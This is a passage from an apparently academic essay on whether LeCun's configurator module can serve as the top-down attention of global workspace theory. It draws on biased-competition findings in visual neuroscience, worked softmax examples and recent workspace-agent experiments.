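A separate controller might still be better at coordinating the modules. When the robot moves from finding the screw to tightening it, the perception, world model, cost and actor modules all have to change together. If the cost module continued to favour finding screws, the robot might go back to the drawer with the screw already in its gripper. In the Conscious Turing Machine, a broadcast reaches every processor at once, but how much work each processor does on it depends partly on that processor's own priorities. If four modules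 each had an independent 90 per cent chance of making the change, all four would make it only 66 per cent of the time. A configurator could set all four with one decision, though a mistake in that decision would misdirect the whole agent.

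## Whether issuing settings amounts to selecting contents

A controller that resets four modules at once may still never single out a screw, a pen or a plume of smoke for them to work on. This is the main charge against treating the configurator as the attention of global workspace theory. The charge is a reconstruction from two published statements. Butlin and colleagues write that a limited workspace requires a selective attention mechanism to determine what enters it. LeCun writes that the configurator modulates the parameters and attention circuits of the other modules. The argument runs as follows:

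1. A workspace needs a mechanism that selects particular information to enter it.
2. The configurator only changes how other modules work.
3. Changing how modules work does not select particular information.
4. So the configurator does not supply the mechanism that a workspace needs.

The argument depends on its third step, which is its weakest premise and is easy to leave unstated because it sounds obvious. Fitting a finer mesh to a sieve changes how the sieve works and which stones get through. Whoever fits the mesh chooses the size of stone that can pass, without handling any stones, but which particular stones pass also depends on what goes into the sieve. If the configurator's settings act like the mesh, they only partly determine which contents are selected.

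The first premise is also ambiguous. If "mechanism" means a single component that does all the selecting, a workspace doesn't need one. In the Conscious Turing Machine, a tournament selects a chunk although no component compares all the candidates. If "mechanism" means whatever arrangement does the selecting, the premise is true, but the argument shows only that the configurator is not the whole arrangement. Its defenders can accept that and still hold that it does the top-down part of the selecting.

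### Four grades of control

How much a setting contributes to selection depends on what it controls. Suppose the robot is looking into the drawer. Its controller could set a goal, such as having a screw in the gripper, which would change how the robot rates predicted futures but not how it sees the drawer. It could raise the gain on a feature, such as a metallic glint, which would strengthen the robot's response to every screw, nail and coin in view. It could open or close a path between modules, for instance to keep microphone input from reaching the world model. Or it could pick a particular item, such as the screw beside the pen, and pass on only that.

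Setting a goal or a gain doesn't determine which content is selected, because that also depends on which contents are available. Closing a path excludes everything that would have travelled along it, but doesn't determine which of the remaining contents will have the most influence. Only picking a particular item fully determines the selection.

Neither LeCun nor Dupoux and colleagues use these grades, so the placements in the table are a reconstruction.

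| Grade of control | Configurator | System M |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal | Weights on the cost; tokens that specify a condition for the critic; adjustments to the policy for routine behaviour | Targets and internal rewards |
| Raising the gain on a kind of feature | Weights in perception's low layers; tokens in the high layers of perception and in the world model; the distribution of latent variables | None stated |
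| Opening or closing a path | Routing signals; switching on sub-networks; gates in the world model | Pathways between the learning systems, sensors, motors and memory |
| Picking a particular item | None stated, though a token may describe only one object | None stated, though some related methods pick individual memories |

A token can come close to picking an item. One that means "small, metallic and threaded" raises the gain on a kind of object, but if the drawer contains only one such object, the description singles it out. ConfigWM's queries did this when a colour was enough to identify one block. LeCun's example of a condition for the critic, whether the nut is on the screw, would also have to refer to particular objects if the robot had several of each. But a controller can issue a description without any information about which object fits it. In a drawer with three screws, the same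 token fits all three.

System M mostly opens and closes paths, but Dupoux and colleagues list several existing methods as fragments of it, and some of these choose individual items. In prioritised experience replay, an agent stores its experiences and replays each with a probability proportional to its prediction error. If three memories have errors of 6, 3 and 1, the agent replays them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The selector uses only these numbers to choose a memory, so a controller can select individual items without access to their contents.

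### Competition biased by the task

The configurator's defenders have a stronger reply from research on vision, which suggests that top-down control in the brain may not pick items either. In *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, Desimone and Duncan (1995) described attention as "an emergent property of many neural mechanisms working to resolve competition", rejecting the standard picture of a spotlight that enhances whatever it falls on. Their account is known as biased competition.

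Objects compete for the response of neurons in later visual areas because each neuron responds to a large part of the scene and cannot represent every object in it separately. Near the centre of gaze, a typical receptive field (the region in which a stimulus can affect a neuron) is about 0.2 degrees across in the first visual area of the cortex, but about 25 degrees in the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects.

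The task influences this competition through what Desimone and Duncan call an attentional template, a short-term description of the information that the person or animal needs. The template can specify shape, colour, location or any other property. Much like a setting that primes perception for screws, it is in place before the object appears and gives an advantage to any input that matches it. A pen that looked like a screw would get some of that advantage, which explains why people find a target more slowly among objects that resemble it.

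An object that matches the template can still lose to one that does not, because objects also have competitive strengths that do not depend on the task. Bright, moving and unfamiliar things have such an advantage, and people sometimes notice their own name in a conversation they were ignoring.

Desimone and Duncan cite recordings by Chelazzi and colleagues in which a bias toward one content came before both contents were active and before one prevailed. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to look at the matching picture when it appeared beside another. During the wait, neurons tuned to the target were more active than neurons tuned to the other picture. When both pictures appeared, neurons tuned to each responded at first, regardless of which was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, the response to the non-matching picture was much weaker.

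The effects of brain damage also suggest that control works by changing relative strengths. Damage to one side of the brain often makes people neglect objects on the opposite side, and the neglect gets worse when a competing object appears on the unaffected side. Monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex on one side tend to look towards that side when stimuli appear on both. Damaging the parietal cortex in the other hemisphere as well corrects this tendency. A second lesion can restore the balance between two competitors, but it would be unlikely to repair a device that picks items.

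Workspace theorists don't describe a step in which something picks an item to enter the workspace, though a critic could accept all this for vision and still insist that entry requires one. Dehaene's group treats entry as the outcome of a competition. In the formula that Butlin and colleagues sketch, the query represents the kind of information being sought but doesn't specify an item.

### Two bars in one receptive field

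*Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4* (Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone, 1999) measured how far such a bias can shift a neuron's response. The study recorded from neurons in two intermediate visual areas while monkeys kept their eyes on a central spot and watched for a diamond to appear at one location. Two coloured bars, A and B, lay within the neuron's receptive field. The monkey attended to A's location, B's location, or a place outside the field.

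The neuron's response to both bars together was approximately a weighted average of its responses to each bar alone:

R(A and B) = w × R(A) + (1 − w) × R(B).

When the monkeys attended elsewhere, w averaged about 0.5. In the V2 recordings where attention had a significant effect, w was 0.69 when the monkey attended to A and 0.24 when it attended to B. Suppose a hypothetical neuron fires 40 times a second for A alone and 10 times for B alone. With both bars present, it would fire about 31 times a second when the monkey attended to A and about 17 times when it attended to B. The corresponding weights in V4 were 0.83 and 0.21. Across all the V2 recordings, including those with no significant attention effect, the weights were 0.67 and 0.34.

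Each location contained only one bar, so telling the monkey where to attend was about as close to picking an item as top-down control can come. Yet in the V2 recordings that attention affected most, the unattended bar kept between a quarter and a third of the influence. At this stage of vision, even control directed at a single item favors that item without fully excluding the other.

Reynolds and colleagues reproduced these results with a small model of the neuron. Its response is

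y = E / (E + I + 0.2),

where E is the total excitation from the two bars, I is the total inhibition and the maximum response is 1. Attention to a bar multiplies that bar's contributions to both E and I by five. The bar then dominates both totals, and y moves towards the response that the bar would produce alone. If the bar is absent, its contributions are zero, and multiplying them by five changes nothing. The gain therefore cannot supply a content, only alter the influence of one that is there.

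### What later research supports

Later experiments support the idea that contents have competitive strengths of their own. *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* reports recordings of neurons responding to two overlapping patterns of dots moving at different speeds. When both speeds were low, the faster pattern influenced the response more, even when attention was directed outside the receptive field. The faster dots appeared dimmer, so brightness does not explain their advantage. However, according to *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, a second stimulus suppresses some visual neurons, while others add their responses to the two stimuli. A weighted average therefore describes many neurons well, but not all of them.

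One part of biased competition theory now looks doubtful. In the theory, strengthening the target weakens its competitors, so people who enhance targets strongly should also suppress distractors strongly. Khodayari, Egeth and Courtney (2026), in *Not simply two sides of the same coin*, tested this by having people search for a square or diamond among hexagons. In their first experiment, a letter indicated the target's likely side, and people responded 161 milliseconds faster when the letter was right than when it was wrong. In separate trials, a distractingly coloured hexagon usually appeared in the same place, and people responded 31 milliseconds faster when it did than when it appeared elsewhere.

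The suppression measure in the first two experiments was too inconsistent within individuals to compare with enhancement. In later experiments both measures were consistent, but they did not correlate. This suggests that enhancement and suppression are at least partly separate, although response times are only indirect evidence about neurons. A configurator might then need one setting for what to look for and another for what to ignore. The finding is compatible with the claim that the contents compete under the influence of those settings.

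The brain also seems to open and close paths, although much faster than the configurator would need to. Neurons in the visual area V4 become more and less excitable 30 to 90 times a second, in what is called the gamma rhythm. Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025), in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*, used a tiny electric pulse to trigger extra signals in another visual area, V2, while two monkeys tracked a changing shape. The signals produced a substantial response in V4 only when they arrived in a window lasting about a quarter of the cycle. In the sessions where the pulses disrupted performance, the monkeys missed the target in 31.9 per cent of trials when the signals arrived at the most effective phase, 15 per cent when they arrived at the least effective phase, and 12.5 per cent when there was no pulse.

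This is good evidence that timing determines whether a signal affects the next area, but weaker evidence that the brain uses timing to choose between objects, because the signals were artificial. Earlier studies had, however, found that synchrony between areas increases for attended inputs. A gamma cycle lasts between 11 and 33 milliseconds, so a path that closes in one part of the cycle soon opens again, and a signal about smoke that arrived at the wrong moment could still get through a fraction of a second later. If a configurator closed a path for a whole task, the signal could not get through that path until the task ended.

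### Screw, pen and smoke

A small calculation shows how a gain differs from a closed path. The robot's perception detects a screw, a pen and some smoke, with input strengths xᵢ of 1, 1 and 2. The controller can add a task bias bᵢ to each. A standard function called softmax then converts the totals into shares of influence that add up to one:

shareᵢ = exp(xᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ + bⱼ).

| Situation | Screw | Pen | Smoke |
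|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, smoke at 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Bias of 2 on the screw, smoke at 2 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Same bias, smoke at 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Same bias, smoke path closed | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

Without a bias, the smoke has the largest share because it is the strongest input. The bias reverses this, and the robot concentrates on the screw. When the smoke thickens to a strength of 5, it takes most of the influence even though the controller has changed nothing. The setting determines how strong the smoke must be to overtake the screw (here, above 3), but the smoke's actual strength determines whether it does. If the controller closes the smoke's path, the last row stays the same whether the smoke's strength is 2, 5 or 500.

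A large enough bias almost prevents unexpected inputs from getting through. With a bias of 10 on the screw, smoke at a strength of 5 would have a share of only about 0.2 per cent, and it would overtake the screw only at a strength above 11. If the robot's smoke sensor could never produce a value above 8, smoke could never overtake the screw. Whether a bias lets unexpected inputs through therefore depends on its size relative to the range of possible inputs. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes* makes a similar point about human vision, where the next thing a person looks at depends on whether the top-down bias is strong enough to overcome the visual prominence of other objects.

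The shares are also graded, whereas ignition is all-or-none. In the second row of the table, a module that received the weighted mixture would get two-thirds screw, a quarter smoke and a little pen. A designer could make entry all-or-none by admitting only a content whose share exceeded 0.5. The smoke would then enter in the first situation, the screw in the second and the smoke in the third. With a bias of only 1 on the screw, however, the screw and the smoke would have 0.42 each and nothing would enter. To always admit one content, a system would have to take the largest share and break ties, or let the contents inhibit one another until one dominated.

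### Whether LeCun's agent contains a contest

The objection that the configurator never picks an item therefore fails as it stands, because a controller can do the top-down part of selection by biasing a competition. But there has to be a competition under a capacity limit, so that one content gains at the expense of others. In an early experiment that Desimone and Duncan describe, attention strongly affected the responses of V4 neurons when the target and a distractor were in the same receptive field, but had no effect when one of them was outside it. Later studies found some effects without this direct competition, but much larger ones with it. If nothing in LeCun's agent competes, the configurator's settings change how the agent processes its inputs without selecting among them.

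Perception is the obvious place to look for competition between contents, because LeCun expects it to extract the small part of the world's state that matters for the task, which implies leaving the rest out. But a JEPA, the kind of model he recommends, drops details such as the ripples on a pond because they are unpredictable, not to make room for other contents. It might drop the exact swirls of the smoke and keep the fact that there is smoke, and it would do the same whether or not a screw was present.

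LeCun also suggests adding outputs that must predict variables known to matter for a class of tasks, so that training preserves the relevant information. A designer could use such an output to make sure that the representation includes signs of fire, such as smoke. The smoke would then be included because of a decision made in training rather than through competition among the objects in view.

The transformer blocks that LeCun imagines for perception's high layers and for long-range prediction contain contests between tokens. When information from other tokens is combined to update a token, the attention weights add up to one, usually through the same softmax function as in the calculation above. If the smoke token receives more weight, the screw token receives less. A strong and unexpected input could gain weight even if the configurator's extra token shifted weight towards screws. But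 a block runs many of these contests at once, one for each token in each attention head, and each token's own information also passes to the next layer, so even a token that receives little weight in every contest reaches the end of the network. The contests therefore affect how contents combine without limiting how many get through.

The memory that LeCun proposes for tracking the state of the world contains another contest, because its entries compete for weight in the mixture it returns to each query. One formula he gives for the weights is

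cⱼ = exp(mⱼ) / (γ + Σₖ exp(mₖ)),

where mⱼ is the match between the query and key j, and γ is a positive constant that reduces all the weights when nothing matches well. Suppose a query for small metal parts has match scores of 3 with the screw's entry, 1 with the pen's and 0 with the smoke's, and γ is 1. The weights are then 0.81, 0.11 and 0.04.

If the smoke thickens, the world model updates the value stored in the smoke's entry. The key stays the same, so the match score stays at 0 and the weight at 0.04. Thicker smoke could affect the mixture more only if its stored value became a larger vector. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the module's query, whereas in biased competition a strong stimulus can override the task's bias. A designer could give an unexpected event the most weight by adding a measure of urgency or surprise to each match score. Adding 5 to the smoke's score,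 for example, would raise its weight to 0.86. LeCun doesn't describe such a measure. A module can also make any number of queries, so it could retrieve the smoke's entry with another one.

LeCun's planner must settle on one course of action. If perception has kept the information about the smoke, a plan to leave may be chosen over the plan to fetch the screw. But this is competition between plans, not contents. Desimone and Duncan also expect competition at several levels of processing between the senses and the muscles, since the eyes can move to only one target at a time. Planning would be one such level, but competition there would not make the information about the smoke available to every module.

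In LeCun's text, then, contents compete in the transformers and the memory without a common capacity limit, while plans compete under a strict one. The text doesn't describe a place where contents compete for limited room and a strong enough surprise can win. The gap is in the modules downstream of the configurator, and an engineer could fill it without giving the configurator any new powers. For example, perception could apply the configurator's bias and then pass on only the five objects with the largest shares. The brain may need dedicated machinery for surprises as well. Xia, Chen and colleagues report in *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and the parietal cortex have distinct causal roles in attention driven by stimuli.

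### A test with the settings fixed

An experiment could determine whether a working agent contains such a contest. The experimenter would give the robot the task of finding the screw, record every setting its configurator sends, and hold those settings fixed while varying the contents and measuring what reaches the planner. If the settings were not fixed, a configurator that detected smoke might change them, and the experimenter could not tell whether the contents had competed or the configurator had intervened.

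Evidence for a contest would be that one content gained influence at the expense of another. A change in the planner's input would not be enough, because almost any perception module produces different outputs for different scenes. The design that Reynolds and colleagues used with two bars would work here. The experimenter would show the screw alone, the smoke alone and both together, then increase the density of the smoke. A decoder trained to recover each object from the planner's input could measure how much information about each one reaches the planner.

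If the screw and the smoke compete for room in the representation, the screw should become harder to recover as the smoke gets denser, and beyond some density the smoke should dominate. If the representation has room for both, the smoke should appear without affecting the screw. If a setting blocks the smoke, it should not appear at any density. The smoke could also be undetectable because perception never learned to represent it. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to repeat the test with settings for a task in which smoke matters. If the smoke appeared then, the original settings had blocked it.

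Two further checks would make the result more convincing. The experimenter could add more objects to see whether the total recoverable information levels off, as it should under a capacity limit. In people, *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* reports that brain responses to moving objects weakened as the number of objects increased, which its discussion attributes to biased competition. Because a decoder can recover information that has no effect on the robot's plans, the experimenter could also edit the representation directly, for instance by removing the smoke, to confirm that the planner uses what the decoder finds.

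ConfigWM would be convenient to test first because its query already stays fixed while the robot works. Its success rate fell somewhat in clutter, but this could mean either that lookalikes displaced the target in the planner's input or that they only made the representation less precise. An experimenter could keep the query on a blue block and make a red one steadily larger, brighter or faster. If the red block eventually displaced the blue one in the planner's input, that would show that contents compete and a strong enough one can win. If the red block never appeared there, the query would be acting as a closed path, and the planner would also miss a red block that was about to hit the robot.

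## Whether the controller responds to contents, and how often it acts

Holding the controller's settings fixed can show whether contents compete, but a working controller would keep changing its settings, so it also matters what causes the changes. State-dependent attention is a loop in which what the system represents now affects what it selects next, and that selection changes what it represents. In the dinner-party example, finding aubergines prompts a query about the guests, and the answer prompts another query. A planner that wrote all its queries before opening the fridge couldn't use what it found to choose them, so it would ask the right ones only by luck.

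Control engineers distinguish these arrangements as closed-loop and open-loop control. Write x[t] for what the modules represent at step t and u[t] for the controller's settings. An open-loop controller computes

u[t] = g(task, t),

so it can change its settings over time, but only on a schedule. A closed-loop controller computes

u[t] = g(task, x[t]).

An oven timer is open-loop because it turns off the heat after forty minutes, whatever the state of the bread. A baker who checks the crust to decide when to turn off the heat closes the loop. Whether a controller closes the loop depends on what it reads and how often it acts, which can vary independently. One controller might read everything once before a task begins, while another reads a single number a thousand times a second.

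### What "preconfigures" leaves open

LeCun expects the configurator to find a series of subgoals and configure the agent for each in turn, which implies that it acts at least once per subgoal. He doesn't specify whether it also acts within one. In Meta AI's account of the design, however, the configurator "preconfigures" the other modules for the task, which taken literally means that it sets them up and then does nothing until the task is over.

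How often the configurator acts could vary widely. Suppose a repair has three subgoals, the robot replans 20 times during each, and the actor revises each plan 50 times before settling on it. The configurator would act once if it worked per task, 3 times if per subgoal, 60 times if per plan and 3,000 times if per revision.

Even if the configurator acted only once, the robot could still respond to events, because the actor replans from the latest estimate of the world. If the drawer turned out to be empty, the robot could search the toolbox instead. But it could not change what it was looking for. If the toolbox contained rivets that would join the parts just as well, perception primed for screws might discard them, and the cost module would still reward only finding a screw.

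Updating at each subgoal would help only if the update had a suitable trigger. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the robot arm moved on to the next goal image after a set number of steps, which is open-loop control. A configurator could instead move on when the critic's energy for "find the screw" fell below 0.1. That would close the loop, but only through a single number, which could indicate that the robot had found a screw but not that the screw was too long for the hole. To choose a different next subgoal because the screw was too long, the configurator would have to read the content itself. LeCun's design permits all three versions, since it gives the configurator input from every module but doesn't specify the form of that input.

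### What a controller can learn from summaries

System M, the meta-controller for learning, has nearly the opposite limitation. It can open and close pathways whenever its signals change, but those signals are mostly summaries. If σ(x) is the summary of a situation x, a controller of this kind computes

u = π(σ(x)),

so it must respond in the same way to any two situations with the same summary. A screw that won't turn and a drawer that won't open might both produce a prediction error of 0.8. If System M switched from habit to planning whenever the error exceeded 0.5, it would respond sensibly to both. It could not direct perception to the thread of the screw in one case and the handle of the drawer in the other.

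Dupoux and colleagues do give System M some access to contents, through built-in detectors for things such as a direct gaze or a looming object. Each detector represents something in the world, however crudely, and ten yes-or-no detectors could distinguish 1,024 situations. But simulated evolution has to supply each detector and the response to it in advance, and it is unlikely to have supplied one for a guest who refuses aubergines. System M could register that the planner was uncertain about the menu, but not which ingredient was the problem.

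System M's control is state-dependent in the ordinary sense, because prediction error is part of the agent's present state. Butlin and colleagues mean something more specific, since their dinner-party example depends on what the modules' representations are about. A controller that receives only a measure of how well things are going can decide when the agent should stop and think, but it needs the representations' contents to choose a topic.

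### A router that counts without looking

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a system whose controller acts at every step but never reads the contents it moves. Citing human experiments that link chained operations to conscious control, they chose addition as the task, which children often solve in steps by counting up.

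The system receives a digit from 0 to 9 and an instruction for how much to add, from 1 to 9 in training. It has to produce the last digit of the sum, so adding 5 to 7 gives 2. An input module encodes the digit, which is available only at the first step. An increment module adds one to the value in the workspace, and an output module reports the answer. The router is an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each of 20 steps, it sets one gate for each of the three modules, and the gate values sum to one.

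The workspace at step t is

W[t] = g_in[t] · e_in(V[t]) + g_inc[t] · O[t] + g_out[t] · e_out(D[t]).

g_in, g_inc and g_out are the gates. V[t] is the input module's encoding of the digit, O[t] is the result of incrementing the previous workspace W[t−1], and D[t] is the output module's reading of W[t−1]. e_in and e_out translate from the modules' formats into the workspace's. If the digit is 2 and the instruction is 3, the ideal sequence is as follows.

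| Step | Open gate | Workspace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Input | 2 |
| 1 | Increment | 3 |
| 2 | Increment | 4 |
| 3 | Increment | 5 |
| 4 | Output | 5, which the output module reports |

In the first version of the system, each digit was a one-hot vector, a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the digit's position and 0 everywhere else. The researchers built the increment module by hand to move the 1 along by one place, and trained only the router. Training penalised wrong answers at every step, which encouraged the router to finish quickly. The router learned the sequence without being given it, and reached 100 per cent accuracy across all combinations of digit and instruction.

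The second version received images of handwritten digits. Its increment module also had to be trained, so the researchers first trained it with the correct gate sequences, then froze it and trained the router to find the sequences itself. Accuracy was 90.0 per cent. The router often kept incrementing after it had delivered the answer, which filled the workspace with representations that no longer made sense as digits. These didn't affect the answer because they never reached the output module, and Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen expect better tuning to fix the problem. Still, a router that doesn't read the workspace can't detect when the workspace's contents have become meaningless.

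To test whether the system had learned a procedure or memorised answers, the researchers retrained the one-hot version without some of the instruction values and then tested it on those values. They compared it with an ordinary LSTM and a Transformer, which had more parameters but no specialised modules or workspace. In one test, the networks trained on instructions from 1 to 7 and then had to add 9. The workspace system did significantly better than the other two networks in every condition except one, where they trained on 1 to 7 and had to add 8. The other two networks did worse the further the new value lay outside the training range.

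The networks' internal states suggest why. When the workspace system added a number, its state at each step resembled its state one step later when it added the next number up, as expected of a system that counts. The states of the LSTM and the Transformer hardly changed over time, which suggests that these networks went straight to a memorised answer. However, the comparison favours the workspace system because its hand-built increment module could already add one. The router had to learn only how many times to call that module, whereas the LSTM and the Transformer had to learn addition from examples. The experiment is good evidence that a system can apply a known operation more times than it did in training, but weaker evidence that a workspace produces the advantage.

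The router receives the instruction but not the workspace's contents, so when the instruction is 3, its gates follow the same sequence whether the digit is 2 or 9. The system therefore has a simple form of one half of the fourth condition, querying modules in succession. It lacks the other half, state-dependent attention, because what the modules return does not affect the order in which the router calls them.

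The router is an LSTM, so it has a state that tracks its place in the sequence. But that state records only the instruction and the number of steps taken, and nothing the input or increment module produces can alter it. The increment module is the part of the system that responds to contents, turning a 2 into a 3 and an 8 into a 9.

The router would fail if the task changed slightly. Suppose the instruction were to keep adding one until the workspace held a 7. This takes five increments from 2 but only one from 6. A router that received only the target would have to use the same sequence for all ten digits, so it would be right for just one of them. An increment module that left a 7 unchanged would solve the problem, but then the module, not the router, would be responding to the content. Searching drawers until a screw turns up is the same kind of task. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen note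 that a future router could open its gates according to the contents of the workspace and the modules, as VanRullen and Kanai had envisioned.

### Attention that reads the workspace

In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) had already tried to build an agent that meets all four conditions. It has one module for vision and one for hearing, and its workspace is a working memory that it updates at every step. The attention mechanism forms queries from the previous working memory, the current image and the current sound. It compares them with keys from the same three sources and from an empty option, which lets it attend to nothing. The resulting weights determine how much each source contributes to the new working memory. The agent then broadcasts the working memory back to the vision and hearing modules. The same sound can therefore have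 a different influence depending on what the agent has seen and heard before.

In a simulation based on scans of real buildings, the agent had to find an object, such as a dripping sink or a crackling fireplace, by its sound. The sound stopped after a time that varied between trials. At each step, the agent could move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. It learned by imitating 500,000 recorded steps from a program that could already solve the task.

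Dossa and colleagues compared the workspace agent with a simpler agent that had neither the attention mechanism nor the broadcast. They trained five copies of each at five sizes of working memory, from 32 to 512 units. The workspace agent succeeded in about 80 per cent of trials at every size except 256, where some copies did badly. The simpler agent was less reliable, succeeding in over 60 per cent of trials, and became competitive only with larger memories. The comparison does not isolate the effect of state-dependent attention, because the simpler agent also lacked the broadcast.

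The attention weights are more direct evidence about the loop. With a small working memory, the agent mixed sight and sound in proportions that changed during the trial. With the largest, attention went almost entirely to one source and barely changed after the start, yet the agent did about as well. A mechanism that computes its query from the workspace can therefore behave much like a setting fixed in advance. Dossa and colleagues conclude that attention has to be dynamic when the workspace is a tight bottleneck, but not when it is large.

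They count the fourth condition as met because the query depends on the previous working memory. That satisfies the requirement of state-dependence, but there is less evidence that the agent queries modules in succession to perform a complex task. It has only two sensory modules, consults both at every step, and never has to call one because of what the other returned. Its workspace also retained a goal poorly. While the sound was playing, a decoder could often identify the type of object from the working memory, but its accuracy dropped abruptly when the sound stopped.

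Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and two colleagues in VanRullen's group have since tested workspace attention separately from the rest of a system (*An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, 2026). They first trained a workspace that combines several kinds of input, then froze it and added a small selector. The selector starts with an equal mixture of the inputs, computes a query from that mixture, and compares the query with a key from each input to find the final weights. They trained the selector on simple shapes described by an image, a text and a list of numbers, with noise added to two of the three.

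The selector had 4,544 trained parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two rival systems, and outperformed them at most noise levels not used in its training. Everything else was frozen, so the improvement over random weights came from selection alone. A selector trained on one task, such as identifying the colour, also worked on the other four without retraining. In a separate test without added noise, the system assigned genres to films from their posters and synopses. Learned attention raised its macro-F1 score, an average across genres that penalises both missed and wrong labels, from 60.41 to 65.34.

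This selector reads the contents but never receives the task, which makes it almost the reverse of the adding router. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues call it top-down because its query comes from the workspace, but at that moment the workspace holds only a mixture of the current inputs. The selector acts once for each set of inputs. A given poster and synopsis always receive the same weights, whatever the system processed before them. The researchers point out that the mechanism could run over several steps. It would then form a loop, and a task representation in the workspace could affect the query.

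### A loop that runs through the receivers

None of these experiments changes the content of a workspace to see what the system looks up next. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) does this with AFGW, a small language model. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. To produce each token, the modules exchange information through a workspace in four rounds. In each round, these two modules each send their own memory a query that depends partly on the latest broadcast.

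Suppose the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. Asked where the football is, the model answers "room". The researchers then replaced the first module's message with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer would still be "room" if the location module ignored the new message, "kitchen" if it merely passed on the other story's answer, and "hospital" if it used the message to look up Bill in its own memory. The model gave this third type of answer in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when the researchers left the message unchanged. When they kept the new message but restored the location module's original queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the message acted by changing what the module looked up.

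The loop didn't depend on a selector. He and Wu also tested four models in which the four modules and an empty option each had a fixed weight of one fifth, so no module's message was favoured. The broadcast still redirected the location module's queries. The input to the workspace could change from round to round because the modules' messages changed, even though their weights stayed the same.

A controller that acts once per task could therefore belong to an agent that responds to contents at every step, provided the modules respond to a broadcast. LeCun's proposed transformer blocks do something similar on a smaller scale, because each layer's queries depend on what earlier layers have gathered. The configurator could add one token at the start, and the network could do the rest without further input from it. It is debatable whether this would meet the fourth condition, which concerns attention.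 With equal weights, selection happens only in what each module retrieves, not at the entrance to the workspace.

A trained model may also leave a loop in its design unused. He and Wu trained a different workspace model in which one module could read all the records. When they zeroed everything its modules received from the broadcast, the model still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly. The module that could read all the records had learned to chain its own queries and barely needed the broadcast.

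### Whether the theory requires top-down attention

These findings count for or against the configurator only if global workspace theory requires this kind of loop. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini point out that published versions of the theory differ on this. Butlin and colleagues require top-down attention. VanRullen and Kanai mention the distinction between top-down and bottom-up attention but do not include it in their conditions. They require attention to prioritise competing inputs, but do not specify that the system's state must affect the priorities.

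Other summaries of the theory set similarly weak requirements. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, describes the requirement as a central, competitive hub that rebroadcasts information to the whole system. Its diagram shows bottom-up competition at the entrance to the workspace.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree with Butlin and colleagues. They base their argument on what consciousness is useful for: classifying information by importance, keeping the system's picture of the world coherent, coordinating modules and correcting errors. They think bottom-up attention is enough for classification, but the other three also need top-down attention and processing within the workspace. For error correction, they cite an experiment by Langer and Imber (1979) in which the researchers labelled some people "bosses" and others "assistants". Both groups did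 equally well on a coding task while they performed it consciously. Once the task had become automatic, the assistants did worse, apparently because they could no longer check the discouraging label against their own performance.

The experiment supports the claim that conscious access helps people correct mistakes. It is weaker evidence that this access must be top-down, because a mistake that captured attention by being surprising would be just as available for correction. The wider argument also treats a feature that makes a workspace useful as a requirement for being a workspace at all. A system with only bottom-up attention would coordinate its modules badly, but it might still broadcast whatever won the competition.

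Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's second method is to imagine removing a feature from a conscious system and ask whether it would still be conscious. They use it to reject several proposed requirements. For example, they argue that a small capacity isn't essential, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not become unconscious. They admit that their intuitions about top-down attention are weaker and that others could reasonably disagree. One can see why by imagining a person whose attention always went to the strongest stimulus. She would be unable to finish planning a dinner party, but it is hard to believe that she would not hear a loud bang. A supporter of the requirement could reply that she would be unable to pursue a thought, which is much of what a workspace is for.

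Some tests of a workspace can detect whether it stores information, but not whether anything selects its contents. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built agents whose four-slot workspace had no attention controlling what entered. New information went into the first empty slot, or replaced the contents of a particular slot if all four were full, whatever the information was about. Phua's measures of access to information stayed similar as long as at least one slot worked, and collapsed when none did. Phua says that the agents are not conscious, so the result doesn't show that consciousness is possible without top-down attention.

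A mathematical definition from 2026 leaves attention out altogether and has a surprising consequence for the configurator. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, treats part of a network as a candidate workspace if activity in the rest of the network can drive it and its resulting states can affect the rest in turn. He measures the potential strength of this two-way connection, how well the incoming and outgoing signals line up, how many independent routes there are, and how widely they reach across the modules. If pᵢ is the share of the total strength that route i carries, the effective number of routes is

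D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

This gives 1 when one route carries everything and 4 when four routes each carry a quarter. Kanai leaves it to experiments to show which of the measures conscious access requires.

The following application of Kanai's measures to controllers is a reconstruction. The adding router would score zero, because it affects the modules but receives nothing back from them. System M would have few effective routes, because it reads only a few signals. A configurator that read detailed contents and kept adjusting every module might score highly, even though it sent out only settings. Kanai's measures depend on whether different internal states have different effects elsewhere, and a change of weights is an effect. By this definition the configurator could itself be a workspace. Most workspace theorists would probably reject this conclusion, because changing a module's weights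 does not give it the information that there is a screw in the drawer. The calculation would also need Kanai's nonlinear extension, since gates and weights multiply other signals instead of adding to them.

The verdict on the configurator thus depends on how it works and on which version of the theory applies.

| How the configurator might work | If top-down attention is required | If competition and broadcast are enough |
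|---|---|---|
| Sets the modules once per task | Does not supply the loop, though the modules might | No objection to it |
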